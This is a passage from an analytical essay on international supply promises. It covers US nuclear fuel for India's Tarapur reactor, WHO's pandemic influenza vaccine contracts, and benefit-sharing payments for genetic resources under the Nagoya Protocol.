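President Carter's deputy secretary of state, Warren Christopher, defended the decision to keep supplying fuel before the U.S. Senate, mainly by describing what would happen if the United States stopped. India said its obligations lasted only as long as the United States supplied the fuel. It might end the inspections at Tarapur, which would be the first withdrawal of IAEA safeguards anywhere, and reprocess the American fuel it had already used. The Soviet Union had offered to supply Tarapur instead. Soviet troops had invaded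 Afghanistan six months earlier, and Christopher did not want to push India towards Moscow.

Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor of public management, called the plutonium in Tarapur's used fuel a hostage and said that India was close to blackmailing the United States. The fuel contained more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. Rowen also pointed out that the agreement would expire in 1993, so continued fuel deliveries would secure India's restraint for only thirteen more years.

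Senator Abraham Ribicoff thought approving the fuel would invite every other buyer to ask for an exemption. He said that the United States had already made two concessions, by not protesting when India used American heavy water and by shipping fuel in 1979, and that neither had moved India towards full-scope safeguards.

On 18 September the House of Representatives rejected the shipment by 298 votes to 98. Six days later the Senate let it go ahead by 48 to 46. Carter had telephoned wavering senators from Air Force One, according to a New York Times report quoted in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Under the earlier rule for when a holder delivers, the shipment went ahead because of *F*, the value of the cooperation India could withdraw. A buyer with no plutonium in storage and no Soviet offer would probably have lost the vote.

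### Who broke the bargain

The administration had assured Congress that later shipments would have to meet the 1978 conditions. In April 1981 an Indian delegation went to Washington to ask about future supplies. American officials replied that US law left no hope of further supplies and suggested ending the agreement amicably.

India's foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, reported this to the lower house of parliament in the debate recorded in the Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981). He argued that the 1963 agreement had the force of a treaty and that one side could not change it by passing a domestic law. One of the two shipments approved in 1980 still had not left, and some delays were so long that they "almost amount to default". But India still wanted the fuel, and he refused to say that the United States had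 already repudiated the agreement.

Others countered that India had broken the understanding first. Senator John Glenn told the 1980 hearings that India was the one documented case of a country making a nuclear bomb from material meant for a civilian programme, and that it had done so after an explicit warning. Rowen added that India's ambassador had lied in claiming that the explosive was wholly Indian. On this view, the guarantee at Tarapur depended on a shared idea of peaceful use, which India had shown it did not hold.

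India has the stronger case under the Tarapur agreement alone. Christopher, speaking for the American government, testified that India had met its obligations under the agreement. The agreement makes American equipment exports "subject to applicable laws, regulations and license requirements", but that clause expressly excludes enriched uranium, and the fuel clause has no such condition.

The American complaint about CIRUS justifies distrust of India better than it supports a legal claim. A warning sent in 1970 could not change a contract signed in 1960, just as a 1978 statute could not change a 1963 agreement. American officials also chose to keep the CIRUS and Tarapur disputes separate. In August 1974, the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Staff Paper on NSSM 156* (1974) cited a "compelling political need" to confront India over CIRUS, but advised waiting until India had given its assurances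 on Tarapur.

Congress changed the law, and US officials then explained that the law prevented them from delivering. The United States never announced that it was breaking its promise, and no court ever ruled on the matter.

### France takes over the fuel

Ronald Reagan and Indira Gandhi settled the dispute over Tarapur's fuel in July 1982. France would supply the fuel within the terms of the 1963 agreement, the safeguards would stay, and the United States would no longer have to choose between following its own law and keeping its promise to supply the plant. France could do this because it did not yet require full-scope safeguards, a condition it had kept out of the suppliers' guidelines seven years earlier.

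Tarapur kept running on the fuel India had been promised, but France supplied it without having made the promise. Spare parts remained a problem. In 1983 India urgently requested American reactor components, and a group of senators including Glenn responded with *Senate Resolution 198* (1983), which noted that India was still outside the NPT. After the agreement expired in 1993, France insisted on full-scope safeguards and stopped supplying fuel. China sold India fuel in 1995 and Russia did so in 2001, over the objections of most of the Suppliers Group.

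### Countries that had tested nothing

After India's test, Canada also demanded tighter safeguards from Pakistan, which had not tested a nuclear device. Martin records that Canada ended nuclear cooperation with Pakistan in December 1976. Pakistan, like India, was outside the NPT, but the new conditions also applied to countries inside it. At the start of 1977, Canada halted uranium shipments to Japan and the European Community for about a year, until they accepted stricter terms. Japan and West Germany, a Community member, had already ratified the NPT.

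Full-scope safeguards placed no new obligation on NPT members, which had already accepted them. But the restraint on enrichment and reprocessing affected them, because suppliers were now reluctant to sell that technology to anyone. The 1978 Act also directed the president to renegotiate existing agreements so that partners would need American consent before reprocessing fuel. A country that had given up nuclear weapons partly in return for the exchange promised in NPT Article IV could fairly complain that it now faced restrictions because of India's test.

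Such complaints led the IAEA's Board to create the Committee on Assurances of Supply in 1980. At the IAEA General Conference that year, France said it wanted an organised market that would guarantee users a supply at a reasonable price. The buyers on the committee wanted protection against a repeat of Tarapur, where a supplier had added conditions to a signed agreement. The suppliers wanted to remain free to tighten their terms if the risk of proliferation grew. A supplier could not give a firm guarantee and also keep the freedom to respond to another test. The committee suspended its work in 1987 without agreeing on principles to govern supply.

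### The exemption of 2008

India tested again in 1998 and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state. In 2005 George W. Bush offered to reopen civil nuclear trade with India. This required a change in American law and the consent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which by then had 45 members. The group agreed by consensus on 6 September 2008, according to its *NSG Public Statement* (2008).

The 2008 exemption let members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group sell to India's safeguarded civil facilities without requiring safeguards on all its others, according to NonPro Archive's *India NSG Exemption* (2008). India had agreed to separate its civil and military programmes and to place under safeguards 14 of the 22 power reactors it had built or was building. It had also restated its commitment to a voluntary halt to testing. The exemption does not directly mention a future Indian test, as Rediff's *No direct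 reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) noted, but it provides for consultations if a member thinks circumstances call for them. Congress approved the American agreement with India within a month, and the two governments signed it on 10 October, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2010).

Because of its experience at Tarapur, India asked for protection against fuel cutoffs in the new agreement. The United States promised to support an Indian fuel reserve large enough to guard against interruptions, and to convene other supplier countries, such as Russia, France and Britain, if supply failed anyway. Bush told Congress that these commitments were political and not legally binding, which made them weaker on paper than the 1963 promise. But India could use fuel it had already stored without relying on a supplier's promise,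 and a buyer with several suppliers can still get fuel if one of them changes its law.

India objected to changed terms again in 2011, when the Suppliers Group restricted sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries outside the NPT. The Hindu reported that India's foreign minister told parliament that the exemption had involved commitments on both sides and that India's partners must "fully honour their commitments".

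### Fuel but few reactors

Canada, which had led the withdrawal, signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with India in June 2010. Sidhartha's *India, Canada sign civil nuclear pact* lists it as India's ninth, after those with the United States, France, Russia, Mongolia, Kazakhstan, Argentina, Namibia and Britain. Australia and Japan followed. In 2015 the Canadian company Cameco contracted to sell India more than 3,000 tonnes of uranium over five years.

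Reactor output is one measure of how much exclusion had hurt India. The country has little good uranium ore, and in 2008–09 its reactors ran at only about half of capacity. By 2011–12, with imported fuel, they ran at nearly four-fifths.

Reactor sales have gone much more slowly. As of 2026, no American or French power reactor ordered since the exemption is operating in India. Russia is still the only country building large foreign reactors there, at a site it first agreed on in 1988. Part of the reason is a 2010 Indian law that let plant operators recover accident costs from their suppliers, a risk American companies in particular refused to take. India's parliament replaced that law and opened nuclear power to private firms in December 2025, but too recently to have led to any new reactors. Nuclear power supplies about 3 percent of the country's electricity, about the same share as in 2008.

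Thirty-four years of exclusion therefore slowed India's civil programme without stopping its military one. George Vest, an American official who helped set up the Suppliers Group, had written that the 1975 guidelines closed many loopholes but could not prevent a country from developing weapons by itself, as the National Security Archive documents show. India learned to build its own reactors, and with each one it had less reason to accept the suppliers' conditions.

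The suppliers had more to gain from India each year. By 2005 it was a large and fast-growing market, and the United States wanted it as a partner in Asia as China rose. Pakistan, which had also tested in 1998 and stayed outside the NPT, asked for the same treatment, but Bush refused. Pakistan's record of nuclear exports was far worse, since the head of its enrichment programme had sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But India's good record on nuclear exports had not been enough to reopen supply in the 1980s or 1990s, when the suppliers needed India less.

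The Congressional Research Service (2008) reported critics' warnings that the deal would undercut the basic bargain of the NPT, free India's own uranium for weapons, and give China an excuse to supply Pakistan. China later built more reactors in Pakistan, although it said an older agreement already covered them. The damage to the bargain is harder to measure, because no country left the NPT over the exemption. But a government that had joined the treaty to get civil technology could see that India had obtained most of the same trade while keeping its bombs, and that a smaller country could not count on the same treatment.

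## Pandemic influenza: the 2009 vaccine pledges and the contracts that followed

The fuel shipments to Tarapur survived the Senate vote in 1980 largely because India had something it could withhold in return. In late 2006 Indonesia tried to use similar leverage on influenza vaccine makers by refusing to share viruses they needed. More than four years later, the dispute led to contracts in which companies promise WHO a share of vaccine they have not yet made. The swine flu pandemic began during the negotiations, when WHO had only voluntary pledges to rely on.

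### Indonesia withholds its viruses

Influenza viruses change constantly, so vaccine makers need fresh samples. Since the 1950s, national laboratories have sent samples to a network that WHO coordinates. Its specialist centres track new strains and prepare the viruses from which companies make vaccine. The samples passed from countries to companies free of charge.

Late in 2006 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1, a bird flu that can kill people and that many experts feared would cause the next pandemic. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) traces the decision to a vaccine that an Australian company had developed from a strain Indonesia gave to WHO. WHO acknowledged that some recipients had sought patents on modified versions of shared samples without asking the countries that supplied them. Indonesia complained that poor countries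 provided the viruses and companies in rich countries patented the products, which the poor countries then could not afford.

Indonesia's legal argument was that a state controls the resources on its territory unless it has agreed otherwise. It drew on the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that lets countries set terms for access to their genetic resources. Fidler finds the basic claim plausible, because no treaty required countries to share influenza samples and there was little sign that they had shared them out of legal duty. He thinks the appeal to the Convention is weaker, because the treaty was meant to help countries benefit from plants and animals they had conserved, and no one wants to conserve the H5N1 virus.

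The United States replied that withholding viruses would violate the revised International Health Regulations, a treaty on reporting outbreaks that took effect in June 2007. The Regulations require governments to give WHO "public health information". That phrase could be read to include samples, since WHO can't assess a new virus without them, or to cover only facts. The text never mentions a duty to share samples, so Indonesia's narrower reading was at least defensible.

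Indonesia's refusal to share samples was still dangerous. Bird flu had hit the country hard, and without its samples nobody could properly track how the virus was changing there, which put Indonesians and everyone else at risk. But the refusal got results that decades of free sharing had not. In March 2007 the United States and Japan agreed to provide $18 million to help six developing countries, including Indonesia, build vaccine production and a stockpile. On 23 May the World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members vote, asked the organisation's director-general to draft terms for sharing viruses and to propose ways of distributing pandemic vaccine fairly. Indonesia resumed sending some samples that September, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, though the underlying dispute remained.

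Until Indonesia showed that the supply of samples might stop, vaccine makers had almost no reason to worry about losing the cooperation that others could withdraw (*F* in the earlier rule), because samples kept coming whether or not the companies gave anything back.

By 2009 the talks had stalled. *Attitudes towards transfers of human tissue samples across borders* describes disputes over whether the standard contract for handing over a sample should oblige the recipient to share benefits, and whether it should restrict patents on the resulting products. Developing countries wanted the contract to cover both, and developed countries wanted it to cover neither.

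### Two hundred million doses on paper

When WHO declared the H1N1 swine flu a pandemic on 11 June 2009, it had no vaccine and no right to any. By September, 85 of its 193 member states had reported having no access to vaccine supplies, according to PBS NewsHour's *WHO: H1N1 Vaccine Production Falling Short* (2009). The United States offered to share 10 percent of its vaccine, and eight other governments joined the offer: Australia, Brazil, Britain, France, Italy, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland.

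Companies promised much more than governments did. GlaxoSmithKline and Sanofi Pasteur together pledged 120 million doses, about six times the American pledge. CIDRAP's *Three Asian countries top list to get donated H1N1 vaccine* (2009) reported that six manufacturers and 12 countries had pledged 178.4 million doses by 17 December. WHO wanted 200 million, enough to cover about a tenth of the people in 95 developing countries. IFPMA, the manufacturers' trade association, claimed in *Research-based pharmaceutical industry welcomes main conclusions of 2009 flu pandemic response* (2011) that its industry had committed over 80 percent of that target.

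The first donated doses reached a recipient country on 7 January 2010, according to Porter and colleagues, about seven months after the declaration. Afghanistan, one of three countries WHO had chosen in December to be supplied first, received its 500,000 doses on 22 February. Bangladesh had received 12.4 million by the end of July and was still waiting for another 3.2 million.

By 16 April 2010, people around the world had received more than 350 million doses, according to PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. In WHO's delivery list, the countries whose latest shipment had arrived by that date account for only about 9 million doses. WHO's actual deliveries by then were somewhat higher, because some countries had already received a first instalment and got a larger one later. That same month, rich countries were disposing of surplus vaccine while poorer ones reported that they still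 lacked doses, according to IP-Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination In WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010).

WHO delivered 78 million doses in total, 39 percent of the amount pledged. Broken promises explain only part of the gap. By August 2010, signed agreements covered 122 million doses, but the pandemic was ending and demand had fallen.

To receive vaccine, a government also had to request it, sign an agreement with WHO and write a plan for using the doses. Of 97 eligible countries, 86 signed and 83 submitted a plan. WHO at first approved enough vaccine for about 2 percent of each country's population, and released enough for another 8 percent only after the government had confirmed that it could pay to distribute the doses. Countries that already vaccinated against seasonal flu had forms, regulators and refrigerators ready, and Porter and colleagues found that they were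 about 2.4 times as likely as the others to receive donated vaccine at any given point.

Recipients' paperwork can't explain the lack of deliveries in autumn 2009, though, because WHO had no vaccine to send even to a country that was fully prepared. The consequences could have been much worse if the virus had been deadlier. "We were lucky this time," wrote Harvey Fineberg, who chaired the outside review published as WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011). His committee concluded that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic.

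### Australia's order comes first

The United States was short of vaccine that autumn partly because another government was served first. The United States had ordered 251 million doses from five manufacturers, according to CIDRAP's *US reduces order for CSL's H1N1 vaccine* (2010). (Ten percent of that is 25 million, which would explain why American officials sometimes said they had pledged 25 million doses instead of 20 million.) CSL, an Australian company, was to supply 36 million of the 251 million doses for about $180 million.

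CSL also had to supply Australia, which had priority. The Australian government had ordered 21 million doses on 29 May 2009, enough for 10.5 million people to get two each. Manufacturers grow the vaccine virus in hens' eggs, and most manufacturers got less virus than they expected. CSL shifted some production to the Australian order, and its American deliveries fell behind. At the end of 2009 the United States cut its order from 36 million doses to 14 million.

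Australians could get vaccinated from 30 September. Because adults needed only one dose, the government could offer vaccine to everyone, but the Australian Department of Health estimates that only about 18 percent of the population had received it by the end of February 2010.

CSL had signed contracts with two rich governments, and when there wasn't enough vaccine for both, the country with its factory got the vaccine first. Canada had given its own contract to a Canadian company because it feared that foreign governments would restrict exports.

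The delay did limited harm to the United States, which had four other suppliers and adjustable contracts, and by January fewer Americans wanted the vaccine. WHO was in a much weaker position because it had no factory or home government and depended on donors such as the United States, which were themselves waiting for deliveries. Poor yields in the eggs therefore delayed supplies first to the United States and then, some months later, to countries that had placed no orders.

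Australia kept its promise to WHO and gave more than 10 percent of its vaccine order. It donated 2.1 million doses and later another 1.7 million, together 18 percent of the order. The first donation went mostly to Pacific islands and to neighbours such as Papua New Guinea and East Timor. This is evidence of a kept pledge, but Australia had first claim on a local factory's output, and it gave up little once Australians needed half as many doses as planned and most had not come forward for theirs. The rest of the Australian stockpile expired at the end of 2010.

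### How a virus sample becomes a contract

The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. Because it is a resolution, it does not legally bind governments. Its legal force comes from the contracts that accompany shared virus samples.

Suppose a hospital finds a patient with an unfamiliar influenza virus. The national laboratory sends a sample to WHO's network, now called the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System. A standard contract, Standard Material Transfer Agreement 1 (SMTA1), governs every transfer within the network. Under SMTA1, the country that supplied the virus agrees that WHO may pass it to outsiders who accept WHO's terms. Laboratories in the network are not supposed to patent the sample.

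A company or university outside the network that wants the virus has to sign a different contract, SMTA2, with WHO. The recipient may not pass the sample to anyone who has not also signed one. It commits to sharing benefits in return for the virus, but generally remains free to patent what it makes. Developing countries therefore won on one of the two points that had blocked the talks in 2009, and developed countries largely got what they wanted on the other.

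The system was slow because recipients had to finish negotiating before they could receive a virus that might already be spreading. WHO and its partners responded with a "Shipment Notice", which allows the sample to be sent while negotiations continue. A recipient that will not accept the obligations must cancel its request. This is sensible for public health, but it reduces WHO's bargaining power somewhat, because a company that already has the virus has less reason to sign quickly.

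A maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs must choose at least two of six commitments. It can donate at least 10 percent of its pandemic vaccine to WHO, or reserve at least 10 percent for WHO to buy at an affordable price. It can also donate or reserve antivirals on the same terms, but in negotiated quantities. The other two options are to license its technology to manufacturers in developing countries, either on fair terms or without royalties.

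The vaccine options refer to a share of "real-time" production. WHO is supposed to receive its doses as they leave the factory, at the same time as paying governments, rather than months later from whatever those governments have left over. Because the share is a percentage, a company whose eggs yield half as much vaccine as expected owes half as many doses and can still keep its promise.

### Eight percent and two percent

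The signed contracts are less generous than the menu suggests. A company that donated 10 percent of its output and reserved another 10 would set aside a fifth, but many manufacturers have agreed to donate 8 percent and reserve 2, according to Morich, Strobeyko and colleagues (2026) in *Governing Pandemics Snapshot*. The lawyer Adam Strobeyko, who compared the contracts for that collection, considers this arguably consistent with the model text, which allows WHO to negotiate within a range of 5 to 20 percent. That reading works only if the range applies to the two shares combined, since a 2 percent reserve is below the 5 percent minimum.

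Some companies promised more, including Sanofi Pasteur, which agreed to donate 7.5 percent and reserve the same amount. But none of the first nine vaccine makers to sign agreed to license its technology. Licensing would have helped most with the problem CSL's customers ran into, because a country that can make vaccine at home does not need another government's permission to receive it.

Other recipients have different obligations. One diagnostics company reserved 250,000 test kits for WHO, and another firm promised to donate 25 million syringes. Research institutions may have almost no obligations, as some have agreed only to "consider contributing" to the measures listed in their contract.

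By 2026, WHO had signed more than 100 SMTA2 contracts and secured about 11 percent of future pandemic vaccine production, according to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*. It had also secured up to 5 million courses of antiviral treatment and 250,000 diagnostic kits, the same number of kits that a single company's contract provides. The 11 percent is more informative than the number of contracts, because some of the contracts are with universities and promise little.

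The number of doses this would provide depends on how much manufacturers produce. In 2015 the world's manufacturers could make roughly 6.4 billion doses of pandemic influenza vaccine a year. If WHO's 11 percent refers to world output and production reached that level, WHO could claim about 700 million doses, nine times what it delivered in 2010. That would still be one dose for about one person in twelve, and people may need two doses against an unfamiliar strain. WHO would also have to pay for the reserved part.

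### The annual payment

Companies also owe WHO money every year, whether or not there is a pandemic. Makers of influenza vaccines, diagnostics and drugs pay this Partnership Contribution if they use WHO's laboratory network, and each company's share depends on its sales of seasonal influenza products. According to WHO's *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework* (2025), the money helps countries prepare, funds the response when a pandemic comes, and pays for the staff who run the system.

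The companies have paid WHO $355 million since 2012, 97 percent of what it expected, according to Morich and colleagues. (WHO rounds the total to $350 million.) That rate is slightly higher than the 95 percent achieved by the IAEA's Technical Cooperation Fund. The contribution brought in about $28 million a year before rising to $33.7 million from 2025.

The contribution is easy to keep up because it is small, equal to less than 0.4 percent of a seasonal influenza vaccine market worth about $9 billion in 2025. Companies also need the network's help every year to update their seasonal vaccines, so one that stopped paying would be in dispute with a partner it will need again within months. The arrangement resembles Schelling's remedy of small instalments.

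Some of the money has gone into fixing the kind of regulatory weakness that delayed donated vaccine in many recipient countries. The head of Egypt's drug authority credits the programme with helping his agency become the first in Africa to reach the third of WHO's four levels of regulatory maturity for both vaccines and medicines. He said this for an anniversary page, so it is hardly independent evidence, but faster vaccine approval would have saved some recipients weeks or months in 2010.

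### Clauses that could excuse a company

The vaccine commitments are a harder test than the annual payment because they come due only in a pandemic, when every government wants the same doses. Rourke (2019) analysed the framework and its contracts in *Access by Design, Benefits if Convenient*. She concluded that they secure access to viruses for WHO and companies, but may fail during a pandemic to secure vaccines and other benefits for the countries that supply the viruses.

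One reason is that those countries have no contract with the companies. If a manufacturer used an Indonesian virus and then failed to deliver what it had promised, Indonesia could not bring a claim under the SMTA2, because only WHO and the company are parties to it. Strobeyko thinks it unrealistic to expect WHO to routinely take well-funded companies to court or arbitration. Even a successful claim could easily outlast the pandemic, and damages paid two years later would come too late to help the people who had needed the vaccine.

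The contracts also differ on how to settle disputes. The one with the Japanese company Denka Seiken provides for arbitration in Geneva under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce. Others rely on conciliation or require it before arbitration. A conciliator helps the two sides reach a settlement but cannot impose one. Some contracts give little detail on which country's law applies.

WHO publishes the contracts, but some of the terms are in confidential "term sheets" attached to them. Recipient countries cannot check whether a company has kept to terms they have never seen. This weakens the reputational penalty for breaking them, which matters a good deal because legal penalties are slow. Companies have an ordinary commercial reason to keep prices and production plans from competitors, but that reason is much less convincing for a clause that decides whether they have to deliver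 at all.

Rourke found broad and confidential force majeure clauses in contracts with manufacturers. These clauses excuse a party from performing when events beyond its control prevent it, and some define such events to include pandemic influenza. Since the vaccine commitments apply only during an influenza pandemic, a company could argue that the pandemic also excuses it from supplying the vaccine it promised.

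That argument would probably fail in its simplest form. The published clauses excuse a delay or failure only if the event caused it, and a company running its factory at full capacity would struggle to explain how the pandemic stopped it from setting aside 8 percent. A company with half its workers ill would have a better case. But even a losing argument, if plausible, can delay deliveries for months in a shortage, and by then the first wave may have passed. Strobeyko proposes that future contracts explicitly list the events that count as force majeure and exclude pandemic emergencies.

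Government intervention is a more ordinary excuse that worries both buyers and donors. The published definitions of force majeure also cover embargoes, requisitions and acts of government. If a government banned vaccine exports until its own citizens had been vaccinated, the manufacturer could show exactly what had prevented delivery and would be excused. The government would have broken no contract with WHO because it had never signed one. In terms of the earlier rule, an SMTA2 raises the legal penalty *L* for the company but leaves it at zero for the government that can block the company's exports.

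WHO has seen this weakness and sought assurances from member states that they would let companies ship WHO's share. Such an assurance would be another political pledge, much like those of September 2009. Because WHO's contracts cover manufacturers in several countries, one export ban would stop only part of the supply. But in a severe pandemic, governments might well impose bans at the same time.

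### A better starting position

Anne Huvos, who heads the PIP Framework's secretariat, calls the framework the "first and only functioning" global system of its kind for public health (Huvos 2026, *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*). She cites its support for 86 countries, in areas from laboratories to pandemic planning, and presents it as a model for other diseases. She acknowledges that its funds are limited and only supplement other sources.

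The strongest evidence for her view is WHO's starting position in 2009, when it had to ask for vaccine after the pandemic had started, negotiate with each donor, and then wait while donors supplied themselves first. In the next influenza pandemic it will start with signed contracts that give it an agreed share of vaccine as it is produced. Even if export bans and force majeure blocked half of what companies have promised, WHO would still receive about 350 million doses, based on 2015 capacity figures. That is more than four times what it delivered in the 2009 pandemic.

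The cash contributions have been paid, but no influenza pandemic has yet tested the vaccine promises. COVID-19 did not test them because the contracts cover only influenza. So "functioning" is a fair description of the payments and the exchange of viruses, but nobody yet knows whether it fits the vaccine promises. Developing countries evidently still prefer contracts to pledges. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that they are demanding binding contracts in the talks on a wider pandemic agreement. Governments now aim to settle the terms by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

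Technology may weaken the bargain that Indonesia forced. A company has to sign an SMTA2 only if it receives a physical sample. *Navigating the policy landscape* explains that genetic sequence data fall outside the framework's definition of the materials that trigger the contract. Some manufacturers can now design an influenza vaccine from a sequence without waiting for a sample of the virus. They may still sign because they want samples for testing or want to stay on good terms with WHO. But a country gains less by withholding samples as manufacturers become able to do more with the sequence alone.

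## The Nagoya Protocol and payments for genetic resources

When Indonesia withheld its flu viruses, it cited a treaty that governments had written mainly with wild plants, animals and microbes in mind. The treaty rests on a bargain called access and benefit-sharing (ABS), in which a country grants access to biological material in return for a share of what others make from it. The companies that turn the material into medicines, enzymes and seeds hold the benefits, and most of them are in rich countries. These companies seldom face a shortage or a security fear, but sharing reduces their profit for as long as the product sells, so the pressure not to share doesn't ease as it does when a vaccine shortage ends.

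### Consent, contract and checkpoint

For most of the twentieth century, collectors treated wild species as open to all. A company could take a plant abroad, patent a drug derived from it and owe the country of origin nothing. The Convention on Biological Diversity, opened for signature at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, recognises each state's sovereign rights over its natural resources. A government can therefore decide who gets access to its genetic resources and on what conditions.

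A collector needs prior informed consent and a contract on mutually agreed terms. Prior informed consent is permission from a government that knows what the collector plans to do. Hampton (2023), in *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole*, describes it as a permit to collect in a specified area. The contract sets out how the user may use the material and what it owes in return. That can be money, such as a fee per sample or a royalty on sales, or help in kind, such as training and laboratory equipment. Hampton points out that the contract makes the bargain legally binding.

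Under the Convention, a provider country could not see what happened to a sample once it had reached a laboratory abroad. The Nagoya Protocol, adopted in 2010 and in force since October 2014, therefore gives duties to the countries where the users work. Each party must take measures to ensure that users on its territory obtained their material with the consent and contract that the provider's law requires. It must also name "checkpoints", such as a research funder or a product regulator, to collect information about how users obtained their material. Provider countries can register their permits with an international clearing-house, which turns each one into a certificate that the user can show abroad. In the EU, users must declare that they have checked the origin of their material, first when they receive a research grant and again at the last stage of developing a product.

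These checks cover whether a permit and a contract exist, but not whether the company has paid. A provider that thinks a company owes it money must bring a claim under the contract, usually in a foreign court or before arbitrators. The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it, so it is not a party to either the Convention or the Nagoya Protocol. Its biotechnology industry, the world's largest, therefore faces no Nagoya checkpoint at home.

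### Where a payment can disappear

Suppose a university biologist collects mud from a tropical lake and finds a bacterium that kills a dangerous fungus. If the lake's country has no access law, she needs no permit, and her own government has nothing to check. If it has one, she will probably sign an academic research contract that includes no royalty and promise to negotiate again if a company takes an interest.

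She deposits the bacterium in a culture collection. Ten years later a company orders it. The original terms should accompany the sample, but paperwork gets lost, and many collections hold older material that nobody needed permission to take. The company's chemists find the molecule that kills the fungus and alter it to make it safer. The contract's definition of a product determines whether the altered molecule counts as a product of the lake. Then the company may sell the project to another firm that has no agreement with the country.

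A provider whose partners are honest at every stage may still receive nothing, because the drug will most likely fail in testing and leave no income to share. To use invented figures, a 1 percent royalty on a drug that sells for $500 million a year over ten years would bring in $50 million. If one sample in 10,000 leads to such a drug, the average sample is worth $5,000 in royalties, and the money starts to arrive more than a decade after collection.

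### Merck, hoodia, teff and rooibos

The most famous contract was signed in 1991, before the Convention. The American drug company Merck agreed to pay Costa Rica's National Biodiversity Institute (INBio), a private non-profit organisation, about $1 million over two years, plus laboratory equipment, for samples of plants, insects and microbes. INBio passed a tenth of the payment to the government for conservation and promised it half of any royalties. The partners renewed the deal during the 1990s and ended it in 1999. Merck never marketed a drug from the samples, so it paid no royalties. It did make the advance payments it had promised, and Costa Rica gained trained staff and a catalogue of its species. INBio later ran short of money and handed its collections to the National Museum in 2015.

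The San people of southern Africa had long chewed hoodia, a succulent plant, to hold off hunger and thirst. In the 1990s South Africa's state research council, the CSIR, patented the plant's appetite-suppressing compounds and licensed them to Phytopharm, a British company, which brought in Pfizer. Nobody had consulted the San, but after journalists and campaigners took up the case, the CSIR agreed in 2003 to give them 8 percent of the milestone payments it received and 6 percent of its royalties. Because these were shares of the CSIR's income, a royalty of 5 percent of sales (a hypothetical figure) would have given the San 0.3 percent of sales.

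Pfizer dropped hoodia that same year. Unilever took it up in 2004 and abandoned it in 2008 over doubts about its safety and effectiveness. By then the San had received roughly half a million rand, less than $100,000. Meanwhile, other firms sold hoodia diet pills around the world, mostly without paying the San anything.

Ethiopia did worse with teff, the grain Ethiopians use to make their flatbread. In 2005 it gave a Dutch company access to teff varieties in return for a share of the profits, licence income and annual payments into a fund. The terms were among the best of any ABS contract of its time. Regine Andersen and Tone Winge, who studied the case for Norway's Fridtjof Nansen Institute in 2012, found that Ethiopia had received about €4,000 and a small research project. The contract ended when the company went bankrupt in 2009. The company's directors had set up other companies, which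 took over the teff business and owed Ethiopia nothing. A Dutch court struck down the original company's Dutch teff patent in 2018, too late to bring Ethiopia any income.

Under a 2019 agreement on rooibos tea, South African processors pay the San and Khoi peoples a levy of 1.5 percent of the price farmers get for the crop. The first year's payment, in 2022, was 12.2 million rand (about $700,000), many times what hoodia had ever brought the San. Rooibos had been on sale for a century, so the levy did not depend on a discovery. In these four cases, the money came from a fee paid in advance and a charge on an existing trade, while shares of future income brought in almost nothing.

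### Thousands of permits and no ledger

Four contracts are weak evidence about the whole system, and the official records don't supply the missing evidence. India's government counted 6,311 certificates worldwide in November 2025. India had issued 3,561 of them and France 964, and only 34 of the 142 countries registered with the clearing-house had issued any. A certificate shows only that someone got permission, whether for a student's frog survey or a drug company's search for new antibiotics.

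Nobody keeps a public record of the payments. Companies and governments often treat the sums as confidential, and much of the return comes as training or shared research, which is hard to price. The Protocol's first official review, in 2018, concentrated on which countries had passed laws and set up checkpoints. Governments did not agree on a global indicator for the money they receive until 2022. Some income may therefore be missing from the available data. India, which keeps better records than most countries, had paid out more than a billion rupees (roughly $12 million) by late 2025, though much of that came from sales of red sanders, an expensive timber, rather than from biotechnology.

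Large unreported royalties are unlikely, because a provider country that had received one would have good reason to announce it, if only to encourage others. The early hopes were also probably too high. In 1996 the economists David Simpson, Roger Sedjo and John Reid calculated that drug companies would pay at most about $20 a hectare to preserve even the most promising habitat, because so many other species might yield an equally good drug. Gordon Rausser and Arthur Small replied in 2000 that scientists know roughly where to look, which makes the best sites worth far more. The contracts since then fit the lower estimate better, so part of the disappointment comes from a bad forecast rather than broken promises.

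### A published sequence makes the sample unnecessary

Digital sequence information (DSI) is genetic data that anyone can copy and use without the physical sample. A scientist reads the genome of the lake bacterium and uploads it to a public database such as GenBank, as most journals require. Without taking anything from the lake, a company on another continent downloads the file, has the useful gene synthesised, inserts it into yeast and sells the enzyme the yeast produces.

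The Convention defines genetic resources as "material" containing functional units of heredity. Lawyers broadly take that to exclude data, according to Hampton, so a company that works from a genetic sequence needs neither consent nor a contract under the Convention or the Protocol. But some of the national rules on pathogens compared in *Navigating the policy landscape* explicitly cover sequences, while some exclude them and others don't mention them.

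Edward Hammond documented for the Third World Network in 2019 that the American company Regeneron had developed an Ebola treatment using a virus sequence from a public database. The virus came from a patient in Guinea, but Regeneron had no benefit-sharing contract with the country. It did choose to give the drug free to patients in Congo. Hampton notes that the influenza contracts offer some protection against this, because a manufacturer that has signed one stays bound even if it later works from sequences alone.

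One person's use of a genetic sequence doesn't limit anyone else's, and once the sequence is published, the country of origin can no longer withhold it. The country could forbid publication, but its own scientists depend on the open databases where sequences are shared. Tracing each use is also impractical, because a researcher may compare one new gene with millions of others in a single search. Governments took up the problem under the Convention in 2016, according to the CBD's *Guide for Parties*, and eight years later they settled on charging companies without tracing which sequences they use.

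### The Cali Fund

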